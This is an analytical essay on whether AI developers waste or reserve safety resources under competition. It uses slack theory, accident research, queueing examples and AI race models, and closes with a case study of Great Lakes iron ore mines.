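The aims a developer serves depend partly on whom it has to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines this question. Redwood, an organisation that works on reducing risks from advanced AI, often assumes that a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and that it chooses the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Usefulness can mean the speed of the developer's progress, in which case a safety measure might reduce it by the same amount as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20 percent.

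In this model, people who want more safety can either invent measures that give more protection for the same sacrifice or persuade the developer to make a larger sacrifice.

The model fits a developer that shares the assessor's idea of safety but has to hurry, perhaps because it thinks a rival one year behind would be dangerous if it took the lead. It can also fit a developer that cares much less about the risks, if that developer bargains with staff who share the assessor's views. Valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company accepts changes up to some total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that reduce risk most for that cost, and because they work there, they can check that the company keeps its word.

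The model fails when a developer acts to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities. Redwood's examples include regulators, the public and poorly informed staff. Outside risk assessors can have a similar effect because they have to focus on points they can justify to their audience. A measure's chance of adoption then depends on how easy it is to explain and verify and on who happens to like it. Some of the effort may go into what Redwood calls "safety theater".

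Two invented developers, Fir and Hazel, show the difference. Each can adopt at most two of the following measures, and each measure would slow the developer's work by 3 percent. The points are also invented.

| Measure | Risk reduction | Public approval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI systems that work inside the company | 30 | 5 |
| Testing models for hidden misbehaviour | 20 | 10 |
| Blocking embarrassing answers | 4 | 25 |
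| Publishing a long safety report | 6 | 35 |

Fir bargains with well-informed staff, so it chooses monitoring and testing, which reduce risk by 50 points. Hazel answers to the public, so it blocks embarrassing answers and publishes the report. These earn 60 points of approval, the most it can get within its allowance, so its efficiency is 1 when measured by its own aim. An assessor who counts risk reduction would instead score Hazel at 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20, because it reduces risk by 10 points compared with Fir's 50.

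Nobody at Hazel is lazy or incompetent, so better management would not close this gap. Stronger pressure of the same kind would not do much either. If the public persuaded Hazel to adopt a third measure, Hazel would choose testing and still leave monitoring, which reduces risk the most, until last. Leibenstein's theory is that firms waste less as pressure rises, but the pressure has to come from people who want the output in question and can tell whether they are getting it.

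A legal limit on a developer's total risk would in principle fix this, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood thinks such a rule is unlikely to work. It expects developers to take risks that regulators would consider insane if they believed the risks were real, so if regulators found that a developer had met the limit, they would probably be relying on an inaccurate assessment.

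Redwood offers reasoning and examples but no data on how often developers behave like Fir or Hazel. It expects both kinds of case and thinks those like Hazel's are plausibly more important. Redwood also measures what developers give up for safety as lost usefulness, whereas a study of unused safety capacity would count staff, compute and money. Both approaches have the same problem of deciding what to count as output.

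### Whose output the score counts

An efficiency score depends on whose definition of output it uses. Shareholders might count profit, including the profit from a good reputation, and safety staff might count interesting research. Members of the public who would suffer in an accident have reason to count only the reduction in risk. By that measure, a team produces nothing by attracting good publicity, and its recruiting counts only if some of the recruits later make the models safer.

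Assessors who agree to measure risk reduction can still disagree about which risks matter. In Redwood's model, "safety" means safety according to whoever is using the model, and Redwood deliberately ignores disputes among people who worry about AI. An assessor who fears that AI systems will seize power and one who fears a wave of fraud would score the same team differently. Statistical methods cannot resolve this disagreement. Leibenstein and Maital (1992), in *Empirical Estimation and Partitioning of X-Inefficiency*, used DEA to estimate X-inefficiency, but DEA compares producers on whatever outputs the analyst lists and cannot show whether those are the right outputs.

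An analyst can still guard against the excuse that every apparent failure serves some hidden aim by requiring the developer to declare its aims before anyone computes a score. Each aim would also need a prediction that could prove false. For instance, if Alder says that a safety group helps with recruitment, it should expect more candidates to turn down its job offers after the group closes.

The analyst could then compute one score for the declared aims and another for risk reduction. A developer that scored badly on both, as Alder might, would probably need better management. Hazel would score 1 on its declared aims and 0.20 on risk reduction, and its managers would be right to say they were doing their jobs well. To raise the risk-reduction score, someone would have to change what Hazel gets rewarded for.

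## The view that slack is a reserve that protects safety

Elm, the hypothetical developer that keeps 30 of its 100 safety engineers free for emergencies, has the same efficiency score as Alder on an ordinary day. Leibenstein's theory suggests that stronger competition would make Elm put those engineers to work or cut their jobs. Management scholars writing at about the same time gave reasons to keep such a reserve.

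### Slack as a cushion

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, who stay only if they get enough in return. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, quotes their definition of organisational slack as the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to hold this coalition together. If each of Elm's 100 engineers earns $1 million a year but would stay for as little as $900,000, their salaries include $10 million of slack a year.

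Cyert and March thought that slack steadies a firm. It absorbs extra money in good years, so people's expectations rise more slowly than the firm's income, and the firm can draw on it to meet its targets in bad years. If Elm suddenly had to cut $10 million, it could hold down pay before it closed any safety project. A developer that already paid everyone only enough to keep them would have to cut work at once.

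Slack also lets a firm accept what Cyert and March called "projects that would not necessarily be approved in a tight budget". When money is short, rival managers criticize any proposal with an uncertain payoff. A proposal to search for a kind of misbehaviour that no AI model has yet shown would probably fare badly, because the search may well find nothing. Cyert and March were writing about ordinary business, so applying their idea to safety research is an inference.

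Economists in the tradition of Jensen and Meckling consider the same resources wasteful. According to Suzuki, they expect managers to spend slack on nice offices, excess pay and unrelated businesses. They also doubt that budgets and audits can stop this, because slack is money without a fixed purpose.

### Measuring slack from accounts

Bourgeois observed in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981) that scholars usually discussed slack without trying to measure it. He proposed several measures, including one that needs only a firm's financial data. Researchers now commonly distinguish three kinds of slack and use ratios like these:

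| Kind of slack | What it consists of | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Available, or unabsorbed | Cash and securities with no set use | Current assets ÷ current liabilities |
| Recoverable, or absorbed | Excess costs built into operations, such as surplus stock and support staff | Overheads ÷ sales |
| Potential | Money the firm could still borrow | Debt ÷ equity (a low ratio means more slack) |

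Such ratios are easy to misread. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, objects to treating all of a firm's cash as slack, because the firm may have reserved much of it for planned spending. A developer with $10 billion in the bank and $9 billion of computing bills to pay has only $1 billion of financial slack. Lewis also suggests dividing slack by research spending. That $1 billion would cover three months of research at a developer with an annual research budget of $4 billion, but less than three weeks at one with a budget of $20 billion.

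Recoverable slack is the kind closest to X-inefficiency, according to a study that Suzuki cites. In a safety team, company accounts would not reveal it. Elm's slack is the time of its 30 spare engineers, whose salaries look like anyone else's, so an analyst would have to measure it inside the firm. *In praise of slack* (2001) defends this kind of slack, meaning time and staff that managers do not constantly judge by short-term efficiency.

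### Too little slack and too much

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, tried to settle the dispute between the two camps with data on 264 departments of two multinational corporations. They found an inverted U, in which departments with moderate slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. They argued that slack encourages people to experiment but also makes them less disciplined about dropping experiments that fail.

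The data came from surveys, which can show that slack and innovation are correlated but have trouble showing which causes the other. For example, a head office might give extra resources to departments that already innovate. Lewis adds that the evidence for a decline in innovation at high levels of slack rests on a few extreme cases, so innovation may just grow more slowly at those levels. Other studies in Suzuki's review found that slack consistently helps innovation or risk-taking, that it consistently harms them, or that they are lowest at moderate levels of slack. The evidence for an ideal amount of slack is therefore weak, and none of it concerns safety.

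Suzuki tries to reconcile these results by separating innovation that refines what a firm already does from innovation that explores things that may never pay off. Firms with plenty of slack are under less pressure to refine, because a missed target hurts them less, but they are freer to explore. Suzuki proposes these ideas without testing them. If they apply to safety teams, extra resources would help the teams look for unfamiliar risks but might slow their work on known ones.

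### The drift towards accidents

Research on industrial accidents makes a stronger case for a safety reserve. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which draws on decades of work at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes work as bounded by three limits, which are bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both habits tend to bring the work closer to an accident. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort, so this drift can happen without anyone making a reckless decision.

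Backup protections can hide this drift. Suppose a developer runs three independent checks on each model, and each check misses a tenth of dangerous faults. Together they miss one fault in a thousand. If a manager drops one check to save time, the remaining two miss one in a hundred. With one dangerous fault a year, the developer would still go a century on average before a fault got through, so the manager would notice the time saved immediately but probably never see a fault get through. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to decay over time.

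One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions by people in different parts of the business. Overloaded trucks and too many passengers made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a move to another port changed how the crew docked. Each group was trying to be efficient in its own area, and none could easily see how the risks added up.

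Rasmussen cited court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations drift towards accidents under cost pressure in a competitive environment. Chernobyl fits this poorly because the plant belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals. Pressure to produce more for less can evidently arise without commercial competition. The reports also cover only organisations that had accidents, and other firms may have cut costs just as hard without having one. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which makes his account more coherent but does not show how common the drift is.

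Leibenstein and Rasmussen both thought that people look for easier ways to work. Leibenstein expected outside pressure to correct this, but Rasmussen thought that pressure to cut costs pushes people in the same dangerous direction. If Rasmussen is right, part of Leibenstein's remedy could make work less safe. Spare staff could slow the drift toward danger by giving overworked colleagues less reason to skip a check.

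Rasmussen himself was wary of relying on wide safety margins, because people adapt to them and use them up. Elm's managers might release models sooner because 30 engineers are standing by, and the reserve would then speed up releases instead of making them safer. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the danger begins and let them practise working near it. *The silence of the slacked* (2025), an article on slack as a cushion, argues that slack can also mute important signals from outside the firm. If Elm's spare engineers quietly repaired every fault, its managers might not notice that faults were becoming more common.

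### Keeping more people than the routine needs

Some organisations that do hazardous work seem to resist the drift. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. They called these high-reliability organisations because serious accidents were rare. The organisations kept more people and checks than routine work required. On a carrier, several people follow each landing over separate channels, and even a junior sailor can halt flight operations.

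This kind of overlap lowers a simple efficiency score even when it catches more flaws. Suppose one inspector finds 90 of a model's 100 flaws, and a second independently checks the same model and finds 9 of the remaining 10. The second inspector reduces the number of missed flaws from 10 to 1, but the pair finds only 49.5 flaws per inspector, so its score is 0.55 relative to one inspector working alone (49.5 ÷ 90).

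The benefit of a second inspector disappears if the two rely on each other. If each one relaxes and misses 40 percent of the flaws, the pair misses 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), which is more than one careful inspector would miss. Redundant staff protect safety only if each person works as carefully as they would alone.

The Berkeley researchers chose these organisations partly for their good records, so the studies cannot show that redundancy produced those records. Still, the Navy, air traffic control and a regulated utility all faced little commercial competition. They were careful despite this shelter from rivals, which Leibenstein associated with waste, and it may have helped them pay for the extra staff.

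### Why a less busy team responds sooner

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a precise reason to keep people free. Imagine that a developer has one incident team, which investigates alarming behaviour by its models. Incidents arrive at random, and the team takes them one at a time in order of arrival. Each takes a day on average, but some take much longer. Under the standard assumptions for a single server (random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times), the average wait before the team starts on an incident is:

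average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average handling time

The busy share is the fraction of its time that the team spends on incidents. Dividing it by the idle share gives the average number of incidents already with the team when a new one arrives. The results for two teams are:

- Busy 70 percent of the time: 0.70 ÷ 0.30 × 1 day = 2.3 days
- Busy 95 percent of the time: 0.95 ÷ 0.05 × 1 day = 19 days

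The busier team handles 36 percent more incidents, but each incident waits about eight times as long. A team cannot save unused time from a quiet Monday for a Thursday when three incidents arrive. The busier team also needs weeks to clear a backlog because only 5 percent of its time is free.

An analyst who counted incidents handled would give the busier team a score of 1 and the other team 0.74 (0.70 ÷ 0.95). That ranking could be backwards if delay is dangerous. If each incident does $100,000 of damage for every day it waits, the average incident does about $230,000 of damage while waiting at the less busy team and $1.9 million at the busier one. Idle time produces some of the safety output that a count of incidents handled leaves out.

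The example overstates the need for idle time because a sensible team would deal with the worst incidents first. If a tenth of incidents are serious and the team drops everything else for them, a serious incident waits only about a tenth of a day even when the team is busy 95 percent of the time (0.095 ÷ 0.905). This works only if the team can recognise a serious incident at once. An odd answer from a model could be a trivial bug or an early sign of deception, and the team may not know which until it investigates.

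### Telling a reserve from waste

Any manager accused of waste can use this defence by calling the waste a reserve. Suzuki notes that even managers find it hard to say exactly which of their costs are excessive. An observer cannot distinguish Alder from Elm by their routine output either.

An emergency can distinguish a reserve from waste, because a firm can put only the reserve to work when a shock arrives. Suppose two developers, Elm and Alder, each have 100 engineers and an efficiency of 0.70. Elm has 30 spare engineers and the rest are fully efficient, while all of Alder's engineers work at 70% efficiency. An incident then needs the work of 25 fully efficient engineers for a month. Elm assigns 25 of its spare engineers and carries on with its routine work, so its efficiency rises to 0.95. Alder has to move 36 engineers to get the same work done (25 ÷ 0.70). Its other 64 do the routine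 work of only 45 fully efficient engineers, and its efficiency stays at 0.70.

One way to test how far slack serves as a reserve is to measure how much a team's total output rises when an unexpected demand arrives, without extra staff, longer hours, or a fall in the amount or quality of its routine work. The condition about hours matters because a team that gets through a crisis by working every weekend has added inputs rather than used spare ones.

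Alder might still pass the test in part. Leibenstein thought that strong enough pressure makes people break their habits, so a crisis could make Alder's engineers more productive for a while. Speed helps distinguish the two firms, because Elm's engineers can start the same day, while Alder would first have to reorganise. Cyert and March would have cared less about the distinction, because in their account slack can help in a crisis even if nobody set it aside for one. The test therefore measures how much of its slack a firm can use and how soon, and a firm may fall somewhere between Alder and Elm.

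The test is harder to apply when disasters are rare, because a reserve may go unused for years before the event that justifies it. Unannounced drills can provide some of the missing evidence, and a study could compare teams' output before and after real incidents. A reserve that passes the test may still be too large. If Elm's worst incident in five years needed only 10 engineers, the case for keeping the other 20 depends on how likely a worse incident is.

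Elm could also keep cash in reserve and hire help when needed. Lecuona Torras and Reitzig argue that a firm gains little from employing surplus staff whose skills it can buy at short notice. Surplus staff are worth having when their knowledge is specific to the firm and takes a long time to build up. Engineers who know the quirks of Elm's models and internal tools probably qualify, while people who could run a standard security check probably do not. Cash is also more flexible. Suzuki points out that a firm can easily turn it into staff or equipment but can rarely turn those back into cash.

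Cost-cutting could remove a useful reserve sooner than it removes waste. If Elm dismissed its 30 spare engineers, its routine output would not fall, and the cut would seem harmless until the next emergency. Dismissals at Alder would reduce routine output at once, unless the remaining engineers became more efficient. Managers who judge cuts by routine output would therefore find it easier to remove Elm's reserve than Alder's waste. Competitive pressure could remove useful reserves in this way even if it also led developers to invest more in safety, as some race models predict.

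## Models in which competition lowers or raises safety investment

Alder and Elm differ in how they use their safety engineers. Formal models of AI competition mostly deal with the earlier decision of how much safety to provide. In most of them, competition makes the race more dangerous, but it can also lead firms to spend more on safety when safety attracts customers.

### A race without a budget

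Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the model that later papers on AI races commonly cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

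The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n among n teams, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at:

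s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, teams in a two-team race choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. In a five-team race they choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe and lowers the five-team risk to 60 percent.

If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because weaker teams take bigger gambles. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 2.1 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

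Safety in this model sets a team back in the race but uses no staff or money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) recast the teams as firms whose capability reflects their talent, money and other resources. These firms also cut safety to improve their chance of winning.

### Dividing a fixed pool

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.

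In the model, splitting the same industry pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. A simpler, invented contest shows one reason. Suppose firms together spend 60 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total. With two equal firms, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 30/60 to 31/61, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. With six equal firms, it raises the chance from 10/60 to 11/61, a gain of 1.4 points. If the extra unit adds the same danger in both cases, each of the six firms has more reason to take it from safety than each of the two.

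Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk when the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety, but it raises the risk when the number is above that size.

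If Alder stopped wasting 30 engineers' worth of work, it would in effect gain 30 engineers. If its managers could assign them to any task, and other developers made similar gains, the model implies that risk would fall in a market with few firms and rise in one with many. This is an inference, because the model does not include wasted staff, but it gives a reason to ask where the recovered resources would go.

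### A race for leadership with a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, follows a race through a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among three uses:

customers + capability research + safety research = 1

In the starting case, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up as models improve because the models help do the research. At these shares, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share would lengthen it only to about 22 months, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

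Safety research builds up knowledge that protects all later models. A year of it at the 5 percent share reduces the danger at each later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. The danger comes both from having a capable model, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds risk with each gain in capability. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but prolongs exposure to existing models. If no safety knowledge accumulated, delay would only add exposure, and the modeled labs would have no reason to slow down.

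The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hoped to gain. Each of the three labs therefore considers only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner.

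These pieces determine how much safer a month's delay must make the takeoff period before a lab will accept it. The paper measures safety here by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least:

labs × discount rate + contest sensitivity × (labs − 1) × prize share

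The discount rate, 0.25 percent a month, is what a lab loses by waiting a month for its reward. Contest sensitivity, 7.5 percent a month, measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds. The prize is half of what the labs stand to gain. For three labs the sum is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent, so a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.0825.

A common rule that sets one research share for every lab counts all of the danger and does not affect who wins. It therefore accepts a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. The calibrated results differ enormously:

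| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab cannot achieve much of this alone. If it adopts the research share set by the common rule by itself, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

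Forcing every lab to spend more on safety also has a limited effect. Raising the safety share fivefold, to 25 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule on research, the chance is 4.1 percent with the same safety share. The effect is limited partly because returns diminish, with five times the safety compute producing only 62 percent more knowledge per month. The labs also respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers.

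The same numbers give a rough idea of what unused safety capacity might be worth. In the starting case, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half comes from the 5 percent share. Suppose this second half is only 70 percent of what known methods would allow, as at Alder. Closing the gap at all three labs would raise total learning by 21 percent (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 0.70 = 1.21). Doubling every lab's safety share would raise it by about the same amount (0.5 + 0.5 × √2 = 1.21), and in the paper this doubling lowers the chance of catastrophe to 67.5 percent. On these assumptions, closing the gap would help about as much as doubling safety compute.

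The paper describes its inputs as illustrative, and none of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to research, and it sets the contest sensitivity to a value that produces this result. No value produces it if takeoff takes less than about 13 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent, but the gap is much smaller.

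The model also fixes each lab's safety share in advance, which limits what it can show about safety investment. If labs could choose this share, they would move compute from customers to safety, because the model gives them no income from customers. The paper therefore shows how competition could make labs faster, but not that it makes them spend less on safety.

### When the danger restrains the rivals

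Rivals may also slow down without a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, for example through alignment research or better-prepared institutions. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

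If the danger is low, the only stable outcome is a race at full speed. If it is high, the race is not stable, and the leader stops to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

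Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. The difference probably comes from timing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only take more risk. Firms can respond later in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so each has reason to fear the other's reaction.

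A simpler game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has three ranges of danger. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each on average. A player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent loses everything with probability p and otherwise earns 121.6 points. Abandoning safety therefore has the higher expected score if (1 − p) × 121.6 is more than 59, which is true when p is below 51.5 percent.

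Against an unsafe opponent, a safe player earns 5.4 points, while an unsafe one earns 68 if no disaster occurs. A player therefore gains by returning to safety alone only if the probability of disaster, p, is above 92.1 percent. When p is between the two thresholds, players have reason to keep whichever approach they both started with, safe or unsafe. The study's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development, which suggests that models with identical labs may understate the danger.

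### When safety wins customers

In the race models, firms win the prize by being fast. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, instead considers firms that lose money when their AI misbehaves. One company provides a model, and several competing firms build it into their services. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

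The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each agency's cost per sale is:

cost = cost with a perfectly trained model + accident penalty ÷ (safety training)^β

More training lowers the cost, but with diminishing returns, and β sets how quickly the cost falls. An agency with lower costs also takes customers from its rivals, which benefits that agency but only transfers business within the industry. Agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

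The paper's formulas show how the gap depends on the number of agencies. The table assumes that β = 1, that the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and that the provider leaves some of the training to the agencies. It scales the values so that the choice of two competing agencies equals 100.

| Number of agencies | Safety training each agency's model gets | Training that maximises industry profit |
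|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |

With five agencies, the excess over the profit-maximising level is 53 percent, compared with 15 percent with two. But each agency's model gets less training than before, because an agency with fewer sales saves less by cutting its cost per sale. In this model, competition raises safety investment above what a coordinated industry would choose, but adding competitors can still lower it.

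The provider, which is the counterpart of an AI developer, may invest too little because its work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of the gain through fees. Suppose that agencies pay by subscription, that the provider captures half of the gain, and that quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's usefulness to them. If the agencies also do some training, the formulas imply that the provider invests about a quarter of the amount that maximises industry profit. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but bargaining one at a time does not produce the extra investment. The provider invests more when there are more agencies, since its work then helps more paying customers.

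The main model has a single provider, so it is of little use for studying competition between AI developers. According to an appendix, rival providers would mainly lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, but only if customers find it hard to switch. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk. Its benchmark is industry profit, which excludes harm to people outside the market, so agencies that exceed this benchmark may still invest less than society would want.

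The opposing results come from a similar mechanism, in which firms overinvest in whatever takes business from their rivals. That is speed in one model and safety in the other, so the effect of competition on AI developers should depend on what wins them customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The race models are probably the better guide to rare disasters, which customers seldom anticipate, while the travel agency model may be the better guide to bad advice or leaked data.

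### No room for waste

None of these models lets a firm pay for safety inputs and then waste them, for reasons that differ from model to model:

| Model | What firms choose | Why no safety input goes to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A level of safety | Safety requires no inputs |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A split between speed and safety | All resources serve one or the other |
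| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | The share of compute for capability research | The same safety share always adds knowledge at the same rate |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed | Safety advances without the firms' help |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | An amount of safety training | Training always lowers accident costs as the formula predicts |

Gan makes the assumption explicit by assigning every unit of compute to exactly one use. In this kind of model, the productivity of a lab's safety research can vary, but competition does not affect it. That simplification is reasonable for studying how much developers invest, but it excludes Leibenstein's question. Models of managers' incentives include slack but not safety.

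### A budget with slack

One way to combine the two is to add slack to the developer's budget:

R = speed + safety + slack

R is the developer's total research spending. Speed is the part that advances its models' capabilities, and safety is the part that reduces risk as effectively as known methods allow. Slack is the part that currently does neither. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

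Two invented developers, Larch and Maple, each have 100 units. Each uses 60 for speed and assigns 40 to its safety department. The department uses 20 of these for safety and the other 20 are slack, so its efficiency is 0.50 (20 ÷ 40). A rival then speeds up, and each developer moves 15 units from the safety department to speed.

| | Speed | Safety | Slack | Safety department on paper | Efficiency |
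|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Larch, after | 75 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Maple, after | 75 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 0.20 |

Larch responds to competitive pressure by cutting slack first. Its managers reassign people whose work was achieving little, so the developer gets faster without becoming less safe. Maple loses safety effort first, because product teams take its most capable safety engineers while badly run projects continue as before.

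The two developers' accounts look the same. A model without slack would treat all 40 units as productive and predict that safety falls by 37.5 percent (15 ÷ 40) at both. In fact, safety does not fall at Larch and falls by 75 percent at Maple.

Larch's slack protects its safety effort only temporarily. If Larch has to move another 15 units to speed, it can take only 5 from slack and must take 10 from safety, which leaves 90 for speed and 10 for safety. After that, each unit added to speed must come from safety, as in the race models. And if Larch's slack was a reserve like Elm's, the first round of cuts already reduced its ability to handle an emergency.

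If the pressure came instead from customers who care about safety, Larch might move 15 units from slack to safety, which would raise safety from 20 to 35 without slowing the company. In a model without slack, any such increase has to come from speed or a larger budget.

Leibenstein's theory favours the Larch case. The Maple case is more likely where managers can't tell which of the 40 units are slack, as in work on rare disasters. Work that prevents failures customers notice should be closer to the Larch case.

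## What competition did to costs and safety in other industries

When a rival sped up, Larch responded by cutting slack, while Maple cut safety. Economists have studied how real mines, factories, airlines and hospitals responded to competition. They have good evidence that competition can reduce waste, but most of that evidence comes from industries whose output is easy to measure. The evidence on safety is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on whether neglecting safety costs a firm money.

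### Iron ore mines under threat

For nearly a century, high shipping costs protected the iron ore mines around North America's Great Lakes from foreign rivals in their main market. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) describes how they lost this protection. Steel production fell sharply in the United States and Europe after 1979, the price of ore in Europe dropped, and Brazilian producers started offering their ore in Chicago. Brazilian ore pellets would have cost over 20 percent more there than local ones in the late 1970s, but over 20 percent less by the early 1980s.

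Labour productivity in the mines had barely changed during the 1970s, but it doubled within a few years in both the United States and Canada. In the Canadian mines, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour, materials and capital combined, was 48 percent higher in 1989 than in 1981.

A mining industry's average productivity can rise without any mine improving. Suppose one mine uses 60 percent of the industry's labour and produces 10 tons per hour of labour, and another uses 40 percent and produces 5, for an average of 8. If the weaker mine closes, the average rises to 10, as it would if both mines improved by 25 percent. Economists call the effect of closing weak producers selection, whereas Leibenstein's theory is about improvement within firms.

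Schmitz used records from eight Minnesota mines to separate the effect of improvements within mines from the effect of closures. In every period measured from 1980, improvements within mines accounted for at least 73 percent of the industry's gain in labour productivity, and closures accounted for at most 7 percent.

Most of the improvement came from new work rules. The old rules barred machine operators from doing simple repairs and divided repair workers into nearly 30 classifications that could not do one another's jobs, so machines often stood idle until the right person arrived. Mines found that they needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators they allowed to help with repairs. At the largest Minnesota mine, total employment halved and repair workers fell from about half of the staff to a quarter. The mine therefore had about three quarters fewer repair workers than before,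 and its output still returned to the old level.

Stigler might have called the workers' idle time part of their pay. Schmitz replies that this cannot explain why the rules also kept machines idle, which he compares to "money being flushed down the toilet". He suggests that owners and workers may have failed to agree on how to share the savings, or may not have trusted each other to keep a bargain. Greenwood and Weiss (2013) formalized his account in *Mining Surplus*. De Alessi would probably call these obstacles transaction costs. Whatever the label, the mines could produce the same ore with far fewer inputs, but did so only once they faced closure.

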